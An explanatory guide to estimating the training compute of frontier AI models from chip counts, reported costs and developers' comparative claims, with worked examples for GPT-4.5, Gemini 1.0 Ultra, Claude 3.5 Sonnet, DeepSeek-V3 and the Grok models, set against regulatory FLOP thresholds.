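OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the training run from the number of chips and the length of the run. The same two figures, combined with the chips' peak speed and utilization (here 30–45%), can give an estimate of compute.

| Input | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | Inferred from satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate |
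| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days | Inferred; probably May to September 2024 |
| Peak speed per chip | 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | Documented by Nvidia for 16-bit numbers; OpenAI's use of them is an assumption |
| Utilization | 30% | 45% | Assumed |

The low and high estimates are:

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 = 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP

100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.45 = 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP

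The middle of this range, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The extremes are unlikely because each requires every input to be at the same end of its range. Epoch AI's ranges for chip count and run length extend from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the utilization range covers the same percentiles and the three inputs are independent, the 80% interval for compute is about 1.3 to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

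OpenAI has confirmed very little of this. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes a talk in which OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company trained across several. These could have been separate groups of chips at Goodyear or included other sites, in which case a count for Goodyear alone may be too low. Goodyear is a plausible site because Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, placed Microsoft's largest training cluster in Arizona, though that doesn't establish that OpenAI used that cluster for GPT-4.5.

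The top of the chip range looks too high for Goodyear alone. Epoch AI's later record of the largest data centers ranks a Google site first in August 2024, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, so by that record no Microsoft site had 100,000 at the time. A run on 100,000 H100s would also have taken about half of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the fleet grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later, which at a constant growth rate would put it at about 200,000 in mid-2024.

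Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below even the low estimate from hardware. Epoch AI inferred this figure from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2 and some errors were about a factor of five, so a 3.8-fold gap between this figure and the middle hardware estimate is not surprising.

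There is also reason to expect the benchmark figure to be too low, because an estimate based on scores understates training compute when a model scores poorly for the compute it used. Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune (2025) that the company originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that the model never showed the expected jump in performance. The hardware estimate is better in this case, even though most of its inputs are inferred. It puts GPT-4.5 well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and probably above California's 10^26.

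### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Two reports give different chip counts for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could have trained it on 14 SuperPods, or 57,344 TPUv4s. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had amassed 77,000 of them for the Gemini effort. Each TPUv4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilization the results are:

| Number of TPUv4s | 90 days | 120 days |
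|---|---|---|
| 57,344 | 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 77,000 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Epoch AI lists the model at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and another outside estimate is 8 × 10^25. A cluster with the smaller chip count would reach the first figure in about 90 days, and one with the larger count would reach the second in about 110. The difference in chip count accounts for a factor of 1.3 between the two estimates, and the difference in assumed run length for the rest.

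Epoch AI's figure, which combines a hardware estimate with benchmark scores, also depends heavily on the assumed length of the run. The hardware estimate came to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A reader who checked the calculation noticed that its description gave a run length of three to six months, while the code used one to six. Using three to six months in the code raised the result to 10^26.

The smaller chip count, 57,344, is the better starting point. Google's 77,000 TPUs for "the Gemini effort" may have included chips for the smaller Gemini models and for experiments, so that number is more useful as an upper limit. Even the smaller count may be slightly too high, because Google kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each SuperPod as spares. Two spare blocks per SuperPod would lower it by 3%. Interruptions also had little effect, since *Gemini* reports that 97% of the elapsed time in its largest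 job went into useful training steps. With 57,344 chips, a run of three to four months gives about 5 to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Available chips and chips in use

The main mistake is assuming that a developer used a whole cluster for one run because the cluster existed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, estimates the site's capacity at 205,000 H100-equivalents. Using that number for GPT-4.5, with the longest run and highest utilization above, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the high estimate. Some of that capacity comes from B200s, which Nvidia only started selling around the end of 2024, after the run had probably finished.

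Even on the right date, a site's total capacity can far exceed what a training run used. Microsoft trained its own MAI-Thinking-1 at Goodyear, starting from a base model that it trained on 8,192 GB200 chips. Those chips are equivalent to about 21,000 H100s, a tenth of the site's capacity in July 2026. The gap can be wider for small models at large sites. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete that many each month.

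Companies have other uses for their chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI called that "pretty irresponsible" in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, and with middle values for the chips and days above, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $370 million, or 7% of that spending.

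Many sites and fleets also have more than one user. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, uses slightly under half of the total. Meta runs large recommendation systems for its social networks on the same kinds of chips it uses to train language models.

A data center's user can also change. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centers lists Anthropic as the user of xAI's Colossus 1 site in September 2024, but Anthropic didn't agree to rent the site until 2026. The user column appears to show the current user, so someone estimating the training compute of a 2024 model could easily credit the chips to the wrong company.

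### Runs across several sites

When a developer spreads a run over several sites, counting the chips at only one of them underestimates the total. It also becomes harder to keep all the chips busy. Patel and colleagues explain that in ordinary training, all the chips must exchange results after each batch of data before any can continue. A signal takes 43 milliseconds to travel through fiber from one US coast to the other and back, not counting delays from network equipment.

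Sites close to each other are the best candidates for a shared run. Patel and colleagues point to three Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away. Their capacities shouldn't simply be added, because a connection between sites shows only that a joint run was possible.

Slow chips can delay the whole run too. In one large run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, utilization fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down, and recovered after engineers removed the slow ones. For a run across several sites without a published utilization figure, it makes sense to assume a value towards the lower end of the usual range.

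### Failed runs and slow starts

Training compute excludes abandoned runs, but reports about when training "began" may refer to the start of one. If a company spent 120 days on training but discarded the first 40, counting all 120 would make the estimate 50% too high. An outsider who sees a busy cluster could also mistake a test run for the final run. OpenAI's staff said they carried out several "very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5.

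The final run can also begin slowly. According to the talk quoted in *GPT 4.5*, the predicted time to completion was once two years, and it fell as engineers fixed problems during the run. A 120-day run that proceeds at half speed for its first 30 days completes 12.5% less computation than it would at normal utilization throughout.

The number of chips may also change during a run. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips partway through. In that case, the estimate should use the average number over the whole run. A cluster that grows steadily from 40,000 to 80,000 chips counts as 60,000.

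### Estimating the length

Without direct evidence, two to four months is a reasonable first guess for the length of a large run. However, Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. If 90 days was typical in 2024, that trend implies about 175 days in 2026. The trend is a weak guide to any particular model, especially a smaller one. For example, Reflection pretrained Beam in 22 days in 2026.

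The length of a training run also has a rough upper limit. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later can do more computation per dollar and get more from it. Epoch AI calculates that this makes runs longer than about nine months a poor choice, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months.

Release dates help date a training run, but training ends well before release because developers still have to test the model and prepare it for users. For GPT-4.5, the gap was about five months if training ended in September 2024. When Epoch AI matched OpenAI's models to the company's spending in 2024, it allowed for a gap of about three months.

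Knowing the months in which a run started and ended still leaves considerable uncertainty about its length. A run "from May to September" could last 94 days, from 31 May to 1 September, or 153 days, from 1 May to 30 September. The longer run would use about 63% more compute on the same chips.

Working backwards from the release date can still rule out some hardware. Suppose a developer releases a model at the end of June, three to five months after finishing a three-month training run. The run then began between late October and late December and ended between late January and late March, so a building that opened in April can't have contributed to it.

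## Converting a reported training cost into compute

Some developers that keep their chip counts secret still say roughly what a model cost to train. Dividing that sum by the price of a chip-hour gives the chip-hours to use in the hardware formula:

training compute = cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak throughput × utilization

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, a dollar buys about 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP. A $20 million run would use 10 million H100-hours and perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On the same assumptions, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million.

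Many published cost figures started out as compute estimates, so it's worth checking where a figure came from before converting it. For example, Denain and Wu (2026) run this formula in reverse to turn FLOP into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Converting such a cost back into FLOP only recovers the original estimate. A cost is independent evidence if it comes from the developer, its accounts or someone who has seen them.

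### What the sum covers

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs in several ways, and the results for GPT-4 differ widely. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. The final training run used up $40 million in hardware value and electricity. The amortized hardware cost was $90 million when it included hardware used for experiments and other development work.

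Amortized cost is the value that the chips lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more computation per dollar. This gives:

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

If GPT-4 ran on 25,000 A100s, as unofficial reports say, then $800 million works out at $32,000 per chip, including servers and networking. The yearly rate of loss at the start of the run is 0.32 and a year has 8,760 hours, so a new chip at that price loses $1.18 of value per hour. Two years later it is worth about half as much and loses $0.62 per hour. Over 90 days, or 54 million chip-hours, the loss at the later rate comes to $33 million. Electricity accounts for part of the difference from $40 million.

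Companies may use a different method in their own accounts. Many spread the purchase price evenly over a fixed number of years. For the same chip, this gives $0.61 per hour over six years or $1.22 over three. The accounting period alone can therefore double the reported cost of a run.

Rental prices also cover the building, its staff and the owner's profit. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on public cloud prices were on average about twice the amortized costs. So the price per chip-hour in the formula has to be the same kind as the reported cost, either rental or amortized. GPT-4's $40 million is an amortized cost, equal to about $0.74 per chip-hour. An outsider who mistook it for a rental cost and divided by $1.50 would get about half the chip-hours, and so 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.0 × 10^25.

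| What the sum covers | How to convert it |
|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | Divide by the rental price per chip-hour |
| Depreciation and electricity for the final run | Divide by the amortized cost per chip-hour, often about half the rental price |
| Buying the cluster | Divide by the price per chip to get the number of chips, then find the length of the run |
| All computing for one model, including experiments | Divide by 1.2 to 4 first |
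| All computing and research staff for one model | Subtract 29–49% for staff, then divide by 1.2 to 4 |
| A company's yearly computing budget | Use only as an upper limit |

The ranges come from Cottier and colleagues, who based the staff share on only four models and included the value of employees' equity. By these ranges, the final run would account for between $13 million and $59 million of a $100 million development cost. A figure that includes experiments and salaries is therefore a poor basis for estimating compute, even when the figure is exact. Electricity matters much less, at 2–6% of the development cost.

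Google's training costs are especially hard to interpret because it doesn't sell its TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPUv4 cost $2,203 to manufacture, while a comparable chip from another company would have cost $12,119. Using a value in between, they estimated that Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $30 million to train. They put GPT-4 at $40 million, although Epoch AI estimates that Gemini took more than twice as much compute. Converting Gemini's $30 million at GPT-4's ratio of compute to cost would give about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini.

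### The price of a chip-hour

The conversion must use the GPU price the developer paid when it trained the model, which can differ considerably from today's price or the price on a cloud company's website. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The index combines prices from many sources and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies.

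| Period | One-year contract, per H100-hour | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

For a run in early 2024, using the index instead of the contract price would halve the compute estimate. The contract price is usually the better choice, because the price a lab pays can differ from the market price in the month it trained the model. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most rentals are on contracts of at least six months, at privately negotiated prices, and AI labs often reserve large clusters for four or five years. Some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the same price they agreed two or three years earlier.

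Prices rose again in 2026 because demand for chips exceeded supply. 정 (2026) reported in a Korean news article, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, that the trading platform Ornn listed the H100 at $3.28 per hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. In mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave $2.74 for transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. An assumption of $3 per hour is reasonable for a run in the autumn of 2026 but far too high for one in late 2025.

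Not knowing the type of chip matters less when estimating from cost than from a chip count, because faster chips cost more. Ornn's September price for a B200 was $6.75 per hour, about twice the H100's price for roughly 2.5 times the peak speed. If utilization were the same, treating a B200 run as an H100 run would underestimate compute by about a fifth when estimating from cost, and by a factor of 2.5 when estimating from a chip count.

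When a model is near a legal threshold, the assumed price per chip-hour can determine which side of it the compute estimate falls on. For Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI combined a known training cost with the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral paid 15% more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate would fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

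### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". He declined to give an exact number. Nesov converted the remark into a range of about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with a best guess of 4 × 10^25. Without rounding, his assumptions give:

$40 million ÷ $4 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

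$80 million ÷ $2 × 3,600 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.50 = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The high figure is about 13 times the low one. The last column shows each factor's share of that spread on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate | Factor | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $40 million | $80 million | 2 | 27% |
| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 | 2 | 27% |
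| Numerical precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2 | 27% |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 20% |

No single assumption dominates, so pinning down any one of them would leave a range of at least a factor of 6.7.

The price is the easiest input to improve. Amodei wrote that the training took place 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly February to April 2024. One-year contracts cost $2.20 to $3.10 per H100-hour in the first half of 2024. Nesov's $4 is too high for a company that rents chips in bulk, and his $2 is slightly too low.

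Nesov's cost range also seems high, since "a few" tens of millions is more naturally read as $30–50 million than as $80 million. With these narrower ranges for cost and price, and Nesov's ranges for precision and utilization, the lowest combination gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest gives 8.1 × 10^25. Middle values of $40 million and $2.70 per GPU-hour give 2.1 × 10^25 at 40% of the 16-bit peak, or 3.2 × 10^25 at 30% of the 8-bit peak.

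A reasonable estimate is therefore about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of three. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is well within that range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute was probably above the EU threshold and almost certainly below California's.

Some uncertainty remains about what Amodei's figure covers. He was contrasting the cost of training one model with a company's total spending on research, so he probably left out experiments and salaries. He also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training, which rules out the cost of a teacher model. But he didn't say whether the sum included post-training or failed attempts, or what kind of chip Anthropic used. Google and Amazon, which both make their own AI chips, are major investors in Anthropic and may have charged it less than the market price, in which case the same sum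 would have bought more compute.

### Testing the method on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published enough detail to test the method. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million hours on H800 chips and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, explain that it has the same computing power as the H100 but a slower connection to other chips, so the H100's peak speeds apply. Starting from the cost and assuming 40% utilization gives:

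$5.576 million ÷ $2 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak

$5.576 million ÷ $2 × 3,600 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.40 = 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP with the 8-bit peak

The first result is 21% too high, and the second is 2.4 times the correct figure. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training, so an outsider who knew this and used the 8-bit peak would have got the worse answer. The run achieved 33% of the 16-bit peak, which is 17% of the 8-bit peak. The usual 30–50% utilization range comes mostly from 16-bit runs and shouldn't be combined with the 8-bit peak. Denain and Wu use a lower 8-bit peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but at 40% utilization the result would still be too high, at 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

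Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for H800s because the chips have slower connections. Applying that to the chips' peak 16-bit throughput gives 1.5 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the correct figure is near the top of this range.

The test is easier than a real case because DeepSeek disclosed the price per chip-hour. An outsider who knew only the total and allowed for $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour would have estimated 2.7 to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek's $2 rate was itself an assumption. According to Patel and colleagues, the company mostly runs its own data centers, so the $5.576 million is a count of chip-hours converted to dollars, not a bill it paid. Anyone who can find the chip-hours should use them instead of the dollar figure.

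*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* uses formulas to estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, both close to the reported values. But it puts the cost at only $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's figure

In January 2025, the "$6 million" model became worldwide news. Many people compared that figure with the billions US companies were spending, and critics responded that the comparison was false.

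Patel and colleagues called the headline figure "wrong" and compared citing it to presenting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They put DeepSeek's total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. The company shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used them for trading as well as research. Patel and colleagues also noted that one of the model's main innovations, a more compact form of attention, took a team several months to develop. In *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee, Allen similarly objected that the figure left out the hundreds of experiments that had made the final run possible.

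DeepSeek had already disclosed most of this in its paper, which states that the costs cover only the official training of DeepSeek-V3 and exclude earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* originally said that "the cited numbers are not yet true", but later added a note that this referred mainly to the public reaction, and quoted DeepSeek's disclaimer. Amodei, a competitor, accepted the $6 million as the cost of one run and objected only to comparing it with other companies' total spending.

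DeepSeek's narrow figure is the right one for estimating training compute, although the critics were right about what it costs to develop such a model. Converting the $1.6 billion instead, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, would give 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of about 350.

DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours cover the full training of V3, including post-training, but not the later training that produced DeepSeek-R1. Some critics misdescribed what the figure covers. Allen said that it excluded post-training, and Patel and colleagues said that it covered only pretraining.

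Outsiders can't fully verify the figure. Amodei noted that they can check the model's size, because DeepSeek released the weights, but can't check the number of training tokens. The reported tokens and chip-hours imply a plausible utilization of 33%, but both numbers come from DeepSeek.

### Why a budget isn't the cost of a run

Company budgets are easier to find than the costs of individual runs, but much easier to misuse. According to Epoch AI, press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending on "training compute" at $3 billion. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, that would buy 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about nine times the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so its $5 billion estimate combines the two as research and development. The $2 billion for research in that estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI was spreading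 the cost over two years.

Denain and Wu compared each company's R&D computing budget with the estimated cost of the final training runs for all the models it released in the same period. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their budgets when they went public.

| Company | R&D computing budget | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
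| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain because they depend on estimates of the models' compute. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

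On these figures, R&D budgets were 4 to 10 times the cost of all the final runs together. The factor in the table of cost types is smaller, at 1.2 to 4, but it covers the development of a single model. A company budget also pays for abandoned models, basic research and synthetic data. An outsider who multiplied the budget by the typical share spent on final runs would still have to divide the result among several models.

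The same problem arises with Anthropic, which spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. On the same assumptions, that would buy 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, yet the company has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Broader totals are even less useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that includes serving customers. Epoch AI also reports roughly $50 billion for OpenAI in 2026, but that is a commitment to spend, and it too covers far more than training.

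A budget can still set an upper limit on training compute, and for a small company that limit may be low enough to be useful. Z.ai's $216 million would buy about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, so none of the models it trained with that money is likely to have used more than that. A model could have exceeded this limit, because the $216 million covers only computing bought from other companies, and Z.ai also has some hardware of its own.

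## Interpreting claims such as "ten times the previous model"

Developers that withhold compute figures sometimes announce how a new model compares with an older one. If there is an estimate for the older model, the calculation takes one step:

training compute = compute of the older model × stated ratio

The hard part is working out what the ratio measures. It could be total FLOP, pretraining or reinforcement learning alone, the number of chips in a cluster, spending, or effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending for the year at roughly three times that of 2025. Tripling the estimate for a 2025 model would be a mistake, because that spending covers far more than final training runs, and chip rental prices rose in the meantime.

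Even the company making the comparison may not know exactly how much compute the older model used. The startup Inflection reported that its Inflection-2.5 used "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would give 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5. It lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 instead, because the older Inflection-2 took that much and scored worse. This reason is weak because better data or algorithms can improve a model without more compute. There is a stronger reason to doubt the lower figure. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, so Inflection was probably comparing its own run with a guess. If that guess was 2.5 × 10^25, Inflection-2.5 used exactly 10^25.

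Some comparisons describe only plans. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that training xAI's Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics. An xAI engineer later said that the company could barely get 8,000 running at a time, according to Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, which Interconnects took to mean roughly "10X the compute". Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26.

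### Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI has described both Grok 3 and Grok 4 as tenfold increases, and there is enough information about its hardware to check each step. The chain starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 2. At 40% utilization, 8,000 H100s would take 110 days to do that much computation, which is plausible. This is only a partial check, because Epoch AI also used xAI's statements.

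The clearest claim about Grok 3 is a January 2025 post by Musk, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*: "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." The post specifies the training stage and the older model, and it describes a finished run. It implies that Grok 3's pretraining used 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The launch in February made this less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI's researchers claimed 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, which would mean up to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 15 may be a ratio of chips, since Musk said that Grok 2 had run on the equivalent of 6,500 fully working chips, and 100,000 chips is about 15 times that. *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025) applies both figures to the supercomputer, not the training run. xAI's announcement,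 *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), changed the comparison to "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". That would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the comparison is with GPT-4, or 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP if it is with Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The available hardware supports the lower end of the 10-to-15 range. Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that xAI's Colossus cluster was online with 100,000 H100s (Fortune, 2024), which left about four months for pretraining. At 40% utilization, the cluster would need 88 days for 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP but 132 days for 4.5 × 10^26, which is slightly too long. The next 100,000 chips took another 92 days to install, so they could not have helped before December. Buntz also repeats Wikipedia's figure of 200 million chip-hours, which implies 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list gives 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, but *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reposts values from Epoch's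 database, gives 10^26.5, or about 3.2 × 10^26. For pretraining alone, 3 × 10^26 is the better estimate.

The second step went from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At the launch, Musk said, "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2" (Buntz, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, 2025). Taken literally, that is 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP. But Metacast's transcript of the event, *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), shows that a colleague immediately distinguished two types of training compute. The first tenfold step was in pretraining and the second was in reinforcement learning, so the two factors can't be multiplied. If Grok 3 had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning would less than double the total.

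xAI and its staff have described the second step in several other ways. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports ten times as much of it as for Grok 3, while xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba compared it with rival models.

| Claim | What increased | Compared with | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
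| Grok 3: "10X more compute" | Pretraining | Grok 2 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, before post-training |
| Grok 4: "100 times more training" | Unclear | Grok 2 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Grok 4: "at pretraining scale" | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining, presumably Grok's own | About 6 × 10^26 FLOP, if "scale" means FLOP |
| Grok 4: ten times Grok 3 | Reinforcement learning | Grok 3's reinforcement learning | None, because xAI hasn't published the base |
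| Grok 4: ten times any rival | Reinforcement learning | Other companies' models | None, for the same reason |

The hardware rules out the literal reading of "100 times". Even if all 200,000 chips had trained Grok 4 from early January 2025 until its release on 9 July, at 40% utilization they would have performed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, less than half of what the claim requires.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 17 times Grok 2, which may be a little high. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 246 million H100-hours, which would produce that total only if the chips averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak. At 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements "are often vague", and a range of 3.5 to 6 × 10^26 seems reasonable.

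### How errors grow along a chain

Each step in a chain adds uncertainty. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the combined factor k comes from adding the squares of the logarithms:

ln k = √((ln k₀)² + (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)²)

Here k₀ is the uncertainty in the first model's compute, and k₁ and k₂ are the uncertainties in the two ratios. Suppose the first model's compute is good to within a factor of 3 and each ratio to within a factor of 1.5, so that "ten times" means anything from about 7 to 15. Then:

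ln k = √(1.21 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 1.24, so k ≈ 3.5

Most of this uncertainty comes from the first model. Knowing the ratios exactly would only reduce k from 3.5 to 3, while knowing the first model's compute within a factor of 1.5 would reduce it to 2. Improving the first model's estimate is therefore more useful than checking whether "ten" was really nine. It also helps to restart the chain wherever there is direct evidence, as there is for Grok 3's cluster.

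The errors may not be independent, because companies have a reason to round up. If all three errors were at their limits in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 6.75. A vaguer phrase such as "an order of magnitude" could easily mean anything from 3 to 30 times, and two steps that vague would make the final estimate uncertain by a factor of almost 7.

The formula doesn't account for the possibility of misreading a claim. For example, applying a factor of 3.5 to the claim that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2" gives an interval from about 9 × 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. The whole plausible range for Grok 4 is below that interval.

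### Physical and effective compute

Physical compute is the number of FLOP the chips performed. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over a reference model. tmychow assumes that efficiency improves fourfold a year. At that rate, a model released a year after its predecessor would need only 2.5 times the FLOP to have ten times the effective compute, and one released 20 months after would need no extra FLOP.

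xAI's Grok 4 announcement mentions a sixfold gain in compute efficiency and "over an order of magnitude more compute" in consecutive sentences. The natural reading is that these are separate. If the second figure included the first, though, a tenfold increase would be only 1.7-fold in physical terms.

Anthropic once used effective compute in its safety policy, which required full testing for dangerous capabilities after each fourfold rise. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the model improved on Claude 3 Opus but did not reach that threshold. Yet Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. Some critics thought a fourfold step was too large if scores could rise that much within it. Others asked what Anthropic was measuring, since it had not explained the calculation in detail.

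There are at least two ways to do it. One is to measure how much compute a new algorithm saves when developers train both the old and the new kind of model at the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and then multiply any later model's FLOP by that saving. The other is to ask how much compute the reference method would need to match the new model's performance. They give different answers for overtrained models, as in this example with three models that use the same algorithms:

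| Parameters | Tokens | Physical compute | Effective compute, first method | Effective compute, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 1 |
| 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 | about 1 |
| 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 9 |

The second model takes three times the compute of the first but performs about as well, because it is small and heavily overtrained. By the first method, each release takes three times the compute of the last, so a company that compared each one only with its predecessor would never reach the fourfold threshold. By the second method, the last increase is ninefold and triggers the tests. The second method suits a safety rule better because it tracks the models' capabilities.

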